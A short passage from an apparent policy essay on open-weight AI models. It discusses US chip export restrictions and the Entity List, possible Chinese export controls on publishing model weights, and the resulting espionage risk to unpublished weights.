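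None of these proposals stops a foreign developer from publishing weights. Washington can make developing models slower and more expensive by restricting chip sales. Uren (2026), in *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models*, wrote in July that the Trump administration seemed certain to put some Chinese technology companies on its Entity List, which restricts what American firms may sell to them. Beijing has been considering export controls that could stop Chinese developers from publishing weights, which an American law can't do. But Beijing would adopt them to keep Chinese technology at home, and the companies' unpublished weights would then become a target for American spies.
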